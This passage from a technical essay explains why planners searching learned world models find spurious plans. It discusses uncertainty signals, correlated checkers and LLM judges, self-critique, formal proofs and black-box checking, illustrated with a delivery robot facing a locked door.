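| Variation between seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion | 0.80 | 0.93 |
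| Distance to nearest training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of frames recorded for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The three signals detected failed rollouts clearly better than distance from the data did, but the amount of motion alone worked about as well as they did. The last row also suggests that these scores reflect differences between tasks. Every sequence from the same task has the same frame count, so within a task that count would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

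The correlation of 0.80 pools sequences from all 200 tasks, so part of it may reflect the difference between easy and hard tasks. But a planner compares plans within one task. A signal could reliably identify the hard tasks and still be little help in choosing between two routes through the same building.

The sequences also came from recordings of behaviour, such as random actions, expert policies, noisy versions of those policies and human play, rather than from an optimizer selecting for high predicted value. Hansen and Wang ran CEM in their model to measure task performance, but they do not report how well the signals tracked errors in the plans CEM chose.

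Even when uncertainty estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with model errors, a search can still find plenty of errors to exploit. Suppose that uncertainty and error follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, and that errors have a standard deviation of 1. Among plans with the same uncertainty, errors still have a standard deviation of 0.6. The largest error among 1,000 such plans would average 0.6 × 3.24, or about 1.9, above the error predicted from their uncertainty. A penalty based on that uncertainty would be the same for all of these plans, so it could not separate them.

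Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage. Their results support the weaker claim that poor coverage is one cause. Predictions improved on average when they continued training with tasks, rather than frames, sampled equally often. But on Wall, correcting the position labels fixed most of the failures without any new trips through the rooms. More coverage with the same faulty labels would probably not have fixed them.

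### Imagined futures that look familiar

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested rollouts from optimized policies. They trained Dreamer-type agents, whose policies learn inside a latent world model, on four simulated movement tasks. An ensemble of five networks measured uncertainty about each next latent state. They let the trained policy act for 50 imagined steps, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the imagined and simulated body positions.

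When predictions started from familiar states, the ensemble's uncertainty stayed low while the error in the body positions grew. When they started from unfamiliar states, uncertainty was high at first but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones, and the error still grew. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore indicated which starting states were unfamiliar, but not the errors that built up afterwards.

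Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull towards well-recorded regions of the latent space. After a wrong prediction, the imagined rollout tends to return to situations that resemble the training data. The ensemble then measures how predictable the next step is from the imagined state, not whether the agent would really be in that state. If the delivery robot's model wrongly moves it through a locked door into a typical corridor, every later prediction about driving along the corridor may be confident and accurate for corridors, even though the real robot would still be outside the door.

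The imagined rollouts also systematically overestimated rewards. In these tasks, the regions well covered by the data appear to be those where the agent performs well, so a rollout that drifts back to them makes a plan look better as well as more certain. The model's reward estimates were accurate when it received a real observation before each prediction.

This is a reason to be cautious about carrying over earlier results. The Hopper comparison in *Revisiting Design Choices* used a model of the robot's physical state, and errors in such models often grow into visibly strange predictions on which an ensemble disagrees. Berger and colleagues show an example with a simulated running robot, but they describe their plots of the pull as observations, not definitive findings. Their position measurements also rely on a decoder, which adds some error.

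Liu, Peng and colleagues found the opposite trend in another Dreamer-type agent, with uncertainty rising steadily over the imagined steps in all four of their benchmarks. Two differences might explain this, though neither group tested them. Liu, Peng and colleagues' ensemble predicts the encoding of the next image, while Berger and colleagues' predicts part of the model's internal memory. The agent in the Liu and Peng study also earned a bonus for reaching uncertain states, which would steer its imagined rollouts away from familiar states. Liu, Peng and colleagues' filter would probably keep many rollouts of the kind that Berger and colleagues describe, because the uncertainty in those rollouts disappears after the first few steps while the error continues to grow.

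## What makes a check independent of the model

The ensemble in Berger and colleagues' experiments did not reveal the growing errors because its uncertainty depended only on imagined states, and nothing that happened in the simulator could affect those states.

A check can catch the model's errors only if its result depends on the real environment and its own errors differ from the model's. A coin toss's errors are unrelated to the model's, but the coin lands heads just as often when the delivery robot's door is locked as when it is open. A second network trained on the robot's logs does depend on the real building, where the logs were recorded, but it will probably repeat the first network's mistake about the door.

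### Where checks get their evidence

The table lists several ways the robot's engineers could check the route through the door, ordered from most to least independent in a typical case.

| Check | Source of its evidence | Errors it may share with the planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the whole route | The building | None about the route, unless a faulty sensor misreports the result |
| Push the door once | The door | None about the door, but the rest of the route remains untested |
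| Run the route in a detailed simulator | The floor plan and measurements used to build it | Any false assumption that both contain, such as an unlocked door |
| Ask a model trained on another robot's logs | Those logs | Gaps and sensor faults common to both sets of logs |
| Show a person the imagined route | That person's experience | Anything wrong that looks normal |
| Ask the same model again | The original logs | Nearly all of them |

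The order can change with the circumstances. A caretaker who locked the door this morning is a better source on whether it will open than a simulator built from last year's floor plan. Driving the whole route tests every prediction at once, but the robot may lose a delivery. It is much less risky to push the door, which tests only the prediction the plan's success depends on.

Checks near the bottom of the table can still help when the planner's score leaves out part of the evidence, as Tian and colleagues' round-trip check did on Wall.

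### Partly independent checks

Most affordable checks share some errors with the planner's model. Suppose a planner picks the best of 1,000 equally good plans, so that the optimizer's curse makes the winner's score 3.24 standard deviations too high on average. A second model then scores the winner. Its errors are as large as the planner's and have a correlation of r with them. If the errors follow a joint normal distribution, then for any plan

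checker's error = r × planner's error + an independent part.

The search selected the plan for the planner's error. Selecting for that error doesn't affect the independent part of the checker's error, which still averages zero, so the checker overrates the plan by r × 3.24 on average. The right-hand column below is for a plan that the planner overrates by exactly 3.24.

| Correlation r | Average overrating by the checker | Chance that the checker overrates the plan by more than 1 |
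|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 76% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 still leaves half the overrating in place. A more accurate checker also helps. If its errors are half as large as the planner's, its average overrating is half as large too.

To estimate r, the engineers have to run some plans to learn their true values. A correlation measured on ordinary plans may also underestimate the correlation on plans that a search selects. For example, two models trained in different buildings could make unrelated small errors about corridors and still both predict that every unfamiliar door is open.

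### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

If r is 0, the second score is correct on average, because it played no part in choosing the plan. Hado van Hasselt brought this idea to reinforcement learning in *Double Q-learning* (2010). His algorithm learns two sets of value estimates from different experiences. It uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. This removes the upward bias from selection, but the result can be lower than the value of the best available action, because the first set sometimes picks a worse one.

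The bias returns if the second score is also used to choose the plan. Suppose the planner passes 100 equally good plans to an independent checker and runs the one the checker scores highest. The checker's score for that plan is 2.5 standard deviations too high on average, just as if the checker had done the search. Choosing among 1,000 plans by the average of the two scores works better than using either score alone, but the winner's combined score is still 2.3 standard deviations too high. An unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's value then requires a third source that was not used to choose it.

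Revising a plan until it passes a check has the same effect. If a check wrongly passes 5% of spurious plans, and its mistakes are independent across plans, the chance that at least one of 50 spurious plans passes is 92%. Even real trials can mislead this way when luck affects the outcome. A team that runs 100 policies once each and keeps the best should run the winner again before reporting its score.

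### The share of proposals that are genuine

The chance that a passed plan is genuine also depends on how many of the planner's proposals are genuine. If 1 proposal in 100 is genuine, then 10,000 proposals contain 100 genuine plans and 9,900 spurious ones. A check that passes 95% of genuine plans and 5% of spurious ones will pass 95 of the genuine plans and 495 of the spurious ones. Only 95 of the 590 passed plans, or 16%, are genuine.

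| Genuine share of proposals | Genuine share after one check | Genuine share after two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% |

The right-hand column assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check passes exactly the same spurious plans as the first, running it doesn't rule out any more of them.

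A longer search can lower the genuine share. On Wall, a longer search cut CEM's success rate from 56% to 28%. If this check's error rates stayed the same, the share of failures among the plans that passed it would have risen from about 4% to 12%. In practice the error rates might also get worse, because a search can find plans that exploit errors in the checker as well as the model.

### Language models that judge their own plans

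Many AI agents use a language model both to propose a plan and to judge it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They had the model propose a solution, then asked it in a separate prompt whether the solution was correct. If it answered no, they added its criticism to the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced the self-check with a conventional program that applied the rules of the task exactly.

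| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36–38% |
| Colour a graph | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
| Stack blocks | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Stack blocks, with the terms disguised | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |

(The ranges cover different amounts of feedback from the program. Each task had 100 problems.)

The program's feedback mattered less than its ability to identify a correct answer. When the researchers removed all feedback, asked GPT-4 the same question 15 times and had the program pick out any correct answer, they solved 40% of the graph problems.

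Graph colouring also shows how accuracy can mislead when few proposals are correct. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 500 proposed colourings, of which 118 were correct. It accepted 30, and only 5 of those were correct. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76% of the time.

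Later models have done much better at judging themselves. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used models from October 2024. On block-stacking problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5% when it criticised and revised its own plans, and to 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five criticisms. Replacing the self-criticism with an exact checker raised it to 91.5%. On a package-delivery task, success rose from 61% to 93%, compared with 95% with the exact checker. The most common remaining error was accepting an incorrect plan.

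The gains depended on what the critique prompt contained. The full prompt included the true rules of the task and instructions to go through the plan one action at a time, check that the rules allowed the action, and write down the resulting state. On a harder set of block problems, the first answers were right about 56% of the time, and self-critique with this prompt raised accuracy to 79.5%. Accuracy after critique was 74.4% without the rules, 64.0% without the rules or the step-by-step instructions, and 57.5% when the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan.

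So self-critique can catch a planner's mistakes in applying correct rules, much as a deeper search can in chess. But a delivery robot has no list of rules that are all correct. If its model includes the rule that the door opens when pushed, a careful step-by-step critique will confirm the route in both world A and world B.

A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), compares self-correction with external checking across arithmetic, common-sense, planning and coding tasks. Self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, while external or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every comparison the survey lists. *VReAct* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an agent built on a small, 8-billion-parameter model. When the same model judged the agent, it mostly either agreed or objected without evidence. The paper suggests running a judge during development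 and turning each mistake it repeatedly catches into a fixed automatic test.

### Agreement between different models

Asking several different models is an obvious way to get more independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how independent such opinions are. Their judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared the choices with trusted answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much statistical information as

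n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/r, or about 4.8.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same error correlation would never raise that number above 1.8.

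A few accurate judges can still be better than many independent but weak ones. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. These figures come from judging responses, and the correlations between judges may differ when they judge plans.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own provider. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated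 errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge.

### Human judgments of imagined events

People know things about the physical world that a robot's recordings may not contain. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using this knowledge to repair a world model. A person picks the more physically plausible of two short sequences of events, and the program adjusts the model to fit that choice.

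For a pair of single steps X and Y, the method treats the probability that a person picks X as

p(X) / (p(X) + p(Y)),

where p is the probability that the world model gives to each step. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to an agent passing through a wall and 0.1 to the wall stopping it. The formula then predicts that people will find passing through more plausible 90% of the time. When they pick the other step, training lowers the first probability and raises the second. The question has to be about realism, because a person asked which sequence is better for the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

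RENEW aims its questions at states where the members of an ensemble disagree. In one test, each ensemble member had learned a 10×10 maze from 500 recorded steps and predicted 87.6% of steps correctly. After 1,600 comparisons starting from randomly chosen states, accuracy rose to 93.2%. With the same number of comparisons aimed at states where the members disagreed, it rose to 97.2%.

In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics gave the answers instead of people, so the results show how much correct answers help but not how often people would give them. Each answer also carries little information. A model trained from scratch needed around a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps. The tests measured prediction accuracy and ensemble uncertainty, but not whether a planner still found spurious plans.

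If the program asks questions where ensemble members disagree, it will seldom ask about an error they all share. A person, like a physical rule, can reject a predicted roll through a wall but has no reason to reject one through an open doorway.

### Tracing a real failure to its cause

A failed trial shows that a plan was spurious, but it may not show which wrong prediction caused the failure. On a long trip, the robot's model might have been wrong about the colour of a trolley, the grip of the floor and the door. If correcting the first two errors would still leave the robot outside, only the error about the door matters.

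*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds such errors by replaying the failed run. The method replaces what happened at a chosen set of time steps with what the model had predicted, while the real environment determines the rest. If the score recovers, the set contains a cause. Each step's share of the blame is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the score changes when that step is added to each possible set of other steps. A run with T steps has 2^T possible sets of steps, so the method first tests large blocks, discards those that make no difference, and splits the rest.

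In one experiment, a trained agent scored 21 at the video game Pong. It scored only 15 in a second version, which stood in for the real world and in which the screen sometimes went black. Two of the blackouts explained the whole loss. One came at step 536, but the agent did not lose the point until about step 600, so looking at the moment of failure would not have revealed the cause. In another game, random gusts of wind spoiled ten jumps during a run of 1,000 steps. Undoing two of these disruptions restored the full score, and the method needed only 76 replays to find them.

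The replays take place in the environment, so the evidence they provide is independent of the model. But the method works only if the environment can return exactly to an earlier state, as a simulator can but an office building can't. Li and colleagues used modified copies of simulators and have not yet tried the method on a learned world model. They also assume that the harmful errors are few and do not cancel each other out.

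On a physical robot, engineers can sometimes estimate what a different action would have done without replaying anything. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes the rule

estimated outcome = observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken).

Suppose the model predicts that a gentle push will move the robot 2 metres and a harder one 3 metres. The robot pushes gently and moves only 1.6 metres because the floor is slippery. The rule estimates that the harder push would have moved it 2.6 metres on the same floor. This estimate uses the model only for the difference between the two pushes, because the observed distance already includes the effect of the floor.

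The paper proves that a model trained on ordinary recordings is not enough by itself to answer such questions. The proof again compares two worlds. Let U be a hidden number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One action always gives the outcome U. The other gives U in the first world and 1 − U in the second. Each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both worlds, so their recordings look alike. But if the first action gave 0.2, the other would have given 0.2 in the first world and 0.8 in the second.

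In tests on simulated systems, the task was to find an action that would have reached a goal under the same hidden disturbance. The rule did so in 35–69% of cases. A planner that had the exact simulator but didn't know the observed outcome did so in 14–23%. In these tests, one real observation therefore helped more than an exact model of what happens on average.

The rule assumes that actions and disturbances act roughly as separate forces over a short time. It can fail when objects collide. For example, the model might predict that a gentle push will carry the robot 0.5 metres through a doorway and a hard push 1 metre, when the door is actually locked. If the robot pushes gently and doesn't move, the rule estimates that a hard push would have carried it 0.5 metres through the locked door.

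### Proofs about a model

A formal proof can cover every situation that a model allows, which no set of trials can do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to provide safety guarantees backed by strong evidence. Their framework combines a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model.

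The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose that in the delivery robot's model, the door opens when pushed. A verifier can then prove that the route reaches its goal, and every step of the proof will be valid in both world A and world B. The plan still fails in world B because the proof started from a false statement about the building.

A more rigorous proof within the model does not reduce the risk that the model is wrong. Suppose a proof limits a plan's chance of failure within the model to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong about something the plan needs. The true chance of failure could then be just over 1%. Almost all of that risk comes from possible errors in the model, so an engineer would gain more by testing the model than by tightening the proof.

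A proof can help with that testing because it shows which claims about the world it relies on. The robot's proof would include the claim that the door opens but not the colour of the trolley, so the engineers would know to push the door. A large neural network gives no such list, and proving anything useful about one is much harder than proving something about a short set of rules.

The world model can also describe a set of possible worlds instead of one. If it allows the door to be either open or locked, the verifier will reject the route through the door and accept the detour. The guarantee then holds for every building in the set. This is a form of pessimism with the same trade-off as before, since a larger set is more likely to include the real building, but fewer plans work in every building in it. The proof cannot establish that the set includes the real building, because that depends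 on facts outside the model.

Engineers can also monitor the system as it runs and switch to a safe backup when an observation contradicts the model. This works for the locked door, where the robot can turn round and take the detour. It would not work if the model were wrong about a stairwell and the robot detected the error only once it was falling.

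## Proposing plans in the model and testing them on the real system

Driving the whole route is the most independent check on the delivery robot's plan, but the robot can make only a limited number of trips. Its planner can simulate thousands of routes in the time one trip takes. In 1999, researchers in formal verification, the field that tries to prove systems correct or find out how they fail, published a procedure that searches a learned model for a promising run and then executes that run on the real system.

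The procedure builds on *model checking*, in which a program searches a model of a system for a *counterexample*, a run that violates a requirement such as "the lift never moves with its doors open". A planner does much the same job. If the requirement is "the robot never reaches the goal", any counterexample is a plan for reaching the goal, and a counterexample that the real system cannot produce is a spurious plan.

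### Black-box checking

Model checking needs a model of the system, which is often unavailable. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) considers a user who has to test a system without seeing its design or code. The user knows which inputs the system accepts, can observe how it responds, and can always reset it to its starting state.

1. Try short sequences of inputs on the system and build a small state machine that fits the results. This machine is the hypothesis.
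2. Search the hypothesis for a run that violates the requirement.
3. If the search finds one, reset the system and execute the run. If the system behaves as predicted, report a bug. If it doesn't, give the run to the learning algorithm, which builds a new hypothesis that fits it, and return to step 2.
4. If the search finds no violation, test the hypothesis against the system on many more input sequences. Give any difference to the learning algorithm and return to step 2. If there is no difference, report that the system passed.

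The learning algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, adds at least one state to the hypothesis whenever it receives a run that the hypothesis predicted incorrectly. The hypothesis never has more states than an exact model of the system needs. For a system with 50 states, the algorithm can therefore produce at most 49 wrong hypotheses, which lead to at most 49 spurious counterexamples.

### A door that locks again

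Suppose that engineers want to test an electronic door with two inputs, swiping a card and pushing. The door beeps at every swipe, and at every push it either opens or stays shut. The requirement is that after two swipes in a row, the door stays unlocked for good. The engineers don't know it, but the door works like this:

| State | Swipe | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | Beeps, goes to 1 | Stays shut, remains in 0 |
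| 1 | Beeps, goes to 2 | Stays shut, goes to 0 |
| 2 | Beeps, remains in 2 | Opens, goes to 1 |

(The machine is an example from Vaandrager (2017), in *Model Learning*, with a door in place of abstract letters.)

The testing program first tries every sequence of one or two inputs. Every swipe produces a beep and no push opens the door, so the first hypothesis has a single state, in which the door never opens.

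The model checker finds that "swipe, swipe, push" violates the requirement in this hypothesis, because the door stays shut when it should be unlocked. The program resets the real door and tries the sequence. The door opens, so the counterexample was spurious. The test also shows that a push after two swipes has a different result from a push after one. Further experiments show that the door's state after one swipe differs from its starting state, because one more swipe and a push will now open it. The new hypothesis has three states and matches the real door exactly.

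The shortest violation in the new hypothesis is "swipe, swipe, push, push", where the first push opens the door and the second fails because the door has locked again. The program tries this sequence on the real door, which behaves as predicted, so the bug is real.

Each counterexample violated the requirement in the hypothesis that produced it, and neither hypothesis showed which counterexample was real. Running each counterexample once on the door showed whether it was real.

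The spurious run also saved work, because it exposed an error in the hypothesis without the broad testing of step 4. That testing takes the most work, because in the worst case each extra state the system might have multiplies the number of tests by the number of inputs. Peled and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth altogether. They compare a machine that always accepts every input with a combination lock that stops accepting inputs after one particular sequence. With 10 inputs and 7 states, there are a million possible combinations, and a test that leaves out the right one gives the same results on both machines. They call such locks pathological, and show that for almost all randomly generated machines, the length of the test needed to find an existing error grows only polynomially.

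### Starting from an inaccurate model

A robot's engineers usually have a world model already, but parts of it are wrong. *Adaptive Model Checking* (Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, 2002) adapts the loop to this situation, which arises in model checking when someone makes a mistake in the model or changes the system afterwards.

Their program searches the old model first and runs any counterexample on the real system. If the counterexample is spurious, the program starts learning a new model, using input sequences from the old model that lead to each of its states and others that distinguish those states. Because the program tries all of these sequences on the real system, errors in the old model can waste experiments but do not carry over into the new one.

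Groce and colleagues tested this on two models of a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across computer memories. They altered the models and chose requirements that the systems violated.

| System | Requirement | Seconds when learning from scratch | Seconds when starting from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states | 1 | 1,234 | 195 |
| 529 states | 2 | 934 | 198 |
| 136 states | 1 | 913 | 7 |
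| 136 states | 2 | 13,917 | 7 |

The paper reports that learning from scratch was 2.2 to 100 times slower, but its tables show a wider range. Learning from scratch was 4.7 to about 2,000 times slower than learning with both kinds of information from the old model (the right-hand column), and sometimes only 1.2 times slower than learning with just the sequences that distinguish states.

Learning from scratch did find shorter violations, because it searched small hypotheses first. In the first row, its violation was 90 steps long, compared with 211 for the other method. An old model can also lose most of its usefulness after a simple change. Groce and colleagues describe a system that now requires a security code before it does anything. Everything after the code works as before, but the old input sequences no longer lead to the same states.

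### Spurious runs that computation can expose

An algorithm can sometimes identify a spurious counterexample without running anything. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), start from a complete description of a program or circuit that has too many states to search. They merge groups of states to get a smaller, abstract model, which allows everything the original can do and usually some things it can't. If the abstract model satisfies a requirement of the kind they consider, so does the original. If the abstract model violates it, the violation may be spurious.

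Their example is a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. The requirement is that the light always turns red again eventually. Suppose the abstract model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead to itself, so the abstract model contains a run that stays in "go" forever.

The method checks this run by following it through the full description. From red, the only real state that matches the first "go" is green. From green, the only one that matches the second "go" is yellow. Yellow leads to red, so no real state matches the third "go", and the run is spurious. The method then splits "go" into green and yellow, which removes the false loop, and searches again. On a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two other model checkers had failed to verify, the method found a previously unknown bug after three such refinements.

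As in chess, the answer follows from a complete description the program already has. No complete description of the delivery robot's building exists, so the robot has to try the door.

A learned model can allow runs that the real system cannot produce and leave out runs that it can. The abstract traffic light only adds runs that the real one cannot produce. The first hypothesis about the electronic door also left out a run in which the real door opened. Groce and colleagues stress this difference because their method has to correct models that are wrong, rather than simplified versions of the real system.

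### Tests on 77 systems

Most engineers who use these methods learn the full state machine first and search it for violations only at the end. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work they could save by searching every hypothesis during learning, as Peled and colleagues had proposed. The study covered 77 systems with a total of 310 known violations of their requirements. The systems included Bluetooth devices, software for two secure communication protocols, and 30 industrial controllers from the RERS 2019 challenge, a competition for verification tools.

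For 118 of these violations, the researchers could also learn the full model. Searching every hypothesis found each of these violations with an average of 3%, and at most 53%, of the queries needed when learning the full model first. A query is one input sequence executed on the system. The average number of queries per violation was 4,047 when searching every hypothesis and 251,733 when learning the full model first.

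Part of the saving came from a monitor that checks every executed run against the requirements, whatever the reason for the run. With the monitor, the method needed on average 79% as many queries as without it. In the electronic door example, the learning algorithm tries "swipe, swipe, push, push" while it builds the three-state hypothesis, so a monitor would have caught the bug before the second search.

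Many of the RERS controllers were too large to learn in full, but the method found 96% of their violations. That figure appears to combine 50 repetitions with different random choices. A single repetition found 278 of the 310 violations on average. All the missed violations were among the 182 from RERS, which implies that one repetition found about 82% of those on average.

The hypotheses that revealed violations had an average of 17 states, compared with 210 for the full systems. One RERS controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it violates 5 of its 17 requirements.

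The method saves far fewer queries when there is no violation to find. Pellen and colleagues compared how many queries the two approaches needed to finish on 43 systems that satisfied at least one requirement. Searching every hypothesis took 92% as many queries as the other approach on average, and 117% in the worst case.

They also tried random testing, which used the requirements but no learned model. It found only 32 of 48 violations, even with ten times as many tests as black-box checking needed. This comparison favours black-box checking, because the researchers selected violations that it could find with moderate effort.

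All of these tests ran on simulations, built from state machines that earlier projects had learned, mostly from real devices and software. The researchers estimate that the same experiments on real implementations would take decades. The simulated systems restarted instantly and always gave the same response to the same inputs. The researchers could also stop learning as soon as the hypothesis matched the system, a moment that nobody could recognise with a real system. Learning the full model of a real system would require further queries to test the model, so the 3% figure may understate the saving.

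The learning part of the method has worked on physical devices. Vaandrager describes a project in which a Lego robot pressed the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The resulting model had only four states, but it revealed a security flaw. Other researchers learned models of nine implementations of TLS, a protocol that secures internet connections, and found new flaws in three of them.

### What a planner can gain from real runs

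A 14-state model of a 3,966-state controller leaves out nearly all of the controller's states, but it can still be used to find runs worth trying. Trying them on the real controller then shows which of the model's predictions are correct. A planner can use an inaccurate world model in the same way, as long as it treats the model's best plan as a proposal to test on the real system.

The Wall experiment by Tian and colleagues gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. At least one of CEM's 30 successive plans reached the goal on 122 of the 148 problems. If the agent could try these plans one at a time and return to the start after each failure, it would solve 82% of the problems instead of 39%, without any improvement to the model. Each search of 9,000 imagined rollouts would require at most 30 real runs.

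Search matters because most plans are not worth trying. In the earlier corridor with ten forks, a robot that picks exits at random gets through about once in a million trips. If one in ten of a planner's proposals works, and the failures are unrelated, the robot needs ten trips on average to get through.

Failures are often related, because searching the same model again will probably produce another plan that goes through the locked door. The model therefore has to change before the next search.

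### Continuous and noisy systems

Robots and vehicles have continuous inputs, such as the position of an accelerator pedal, so a program cannot list every input. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) divides inputs and outputs into a limited number of levels and then learns a state machine. The method also measures how close each run came to violating the requirement. If a car must stay below 120 km/h, a run that peaks at 118 has a margin of 2, and a run with a negative margin is a violation. When the program tests the learned state machine against the system, it looks for inputs that make this margin smaller. On average, the method found violations of more requirements than Breach, a leading testing tool at the time.

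The learned machine does not depend on the requirement being tested, so runs made to test one requirement also reduce the work of testing the next. Similarly, a robot's trips can improve its model for later deliveries to other rooms.

Engineers can test a design on a detailed simulator instead of the real system. Waga notes that a simulator of a self-driving car runs at roughly the speed of real traffic, so every test takes at least several seconds. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019) describes a loop that searches a fast approximation of the simulator for a failure, runs that failure in the simulator, and retrains the approximation if the failure doesn't occur there. This checks failures only against the simulator, which may itself be wrong about the road.

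A single run is less informative when the system is noisy. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, consider a robot that may slip on concrete, grass or mud. Their program learns the probability of each outcome and computes the strategy that is most likely to reach the goal according to the model. It then runs this strategy many times and uses a statistical test to compare the observed success rate with the predicted one. If they differ, the program looks for a run that shows where the model is wrong.

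Suppose the model predicts a 90% success rate and the robot succeeds in only 6 of 10 runs. If the prediction were right, 6 or fewer successes would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the model is probably wrong. Smaller errors take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers need about 70 runs if the true rate is 80% and about 5,700 if it is 89%.

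A robot's run can also come close to its prediction without matching it exactly. The electronic door either opened or stayed shut, but a robot that should roll 2 metres might roll 1.97. If the program treated every difference as an error, it would reject every plan, so the engineers have to decide which differences matter. For example, they could have the program check only whether the robot ended up in the right room.

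Resets are harder to replace. Black-box checking returns the system to the same starting state before every run. A robot can drive back to where it started, but if it has knocked over a vase, the next run begins in a different state. Pellen and colleagues point to an algorithm that learns a state machine from one long run without resets, and they expect it to be easy to combine with black-box checking. Removing the need for resets would still not make dangerous runs safe. Software testers can cause a failure on purpose and restart the program, but sending a robot down a stairwell to test the model's prediction could damage the robot.

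### Retraining on executed plans

Model-based reinforcement learning uses a version of this loop. The agent plans in its world model, executes the plan, and records the states that actually follow. Engineers add these recordings to the training data, retrain the model, and let the agent plan again. Janner and colleagues' short-rollout method and Frauenknecht and colleagues' racing unicycle both relied on such a loop.

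*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* uses this approach under the name Online World Modeling. It runs the planner's action sequences in the simulator and trains the model on what happens. The new data come from the states the planner's search leads to, which the original recordings may not include.

The paper also proposes an alternative, Adversarial World Modeling, that needs no new runs. It makes the small changes to the recorded states and actions that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model on the altered recordings. This makes the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions change, which helps a planner that follows gradients. But without new runs, the method could not reveal that the delivery robot's door is locked.

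Retraining a neural network also doesn't guarantee that the model will fit each new run, as Angluin's algorithm does in black-box checking. After a single failure, the network may still predict that the same action will almost always work. Suppose the robot has recorded 200 pushes on similar doors, all of which opened, and its network cannot tell the doors apart. The robot then pushes the locked door once and adds the failure to its data. If the network predicts the frequency in the data, it now gives the locked door a 99.5% chance of opening. The route through the door is still worth 9.95 on average, compared with 6 for the detour, so the planner proposes the door again. The detour becomes the better choice only after 134 failed pushes.

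A network that recognises the door by its location might learn from only a few failures. Engineers can also give recent failures more weight in training, but the planner might then avoid a good route because a normally unlocked door stuck once.

Running only the plans that currently look best can also leave the model with one-sided data. Shijubo and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Aichernig and Tappler, which mostly executes the best strategy found so far and occasionally tries a random input. The earlier method often got stuck with a strategy that was not the best. The newer method, which also runs experiments to learn what each input does in each state, tended to find better strategies. If a model wrongly predicts that a good route is blocked, a robot that follows only its highest-scoring plans may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

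## Choosing what to test, and what the search never proposes

If a robot runs only its highest-scoring plans, parts of its model stay untested. Testing those parts takes time and may cause damage, so the engineers need to know how much a test is worth. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the delivery robot's door is open. The route through the door earns 10 if it is open and 0 if it is locked, so it is worth 6 on average, the same as the detour. If the robot knew before setting off whether the door was open, it would take the door 60% of the time and the detour 40% of the time, and earn an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. That is 2.4 more than it earns without the test, so the test is worth running if the time and damage involved would reduce the robot's average earnings by less than 2.4.

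The value of a test is the expected result of choosing after it, minus the expected result of choosing now.

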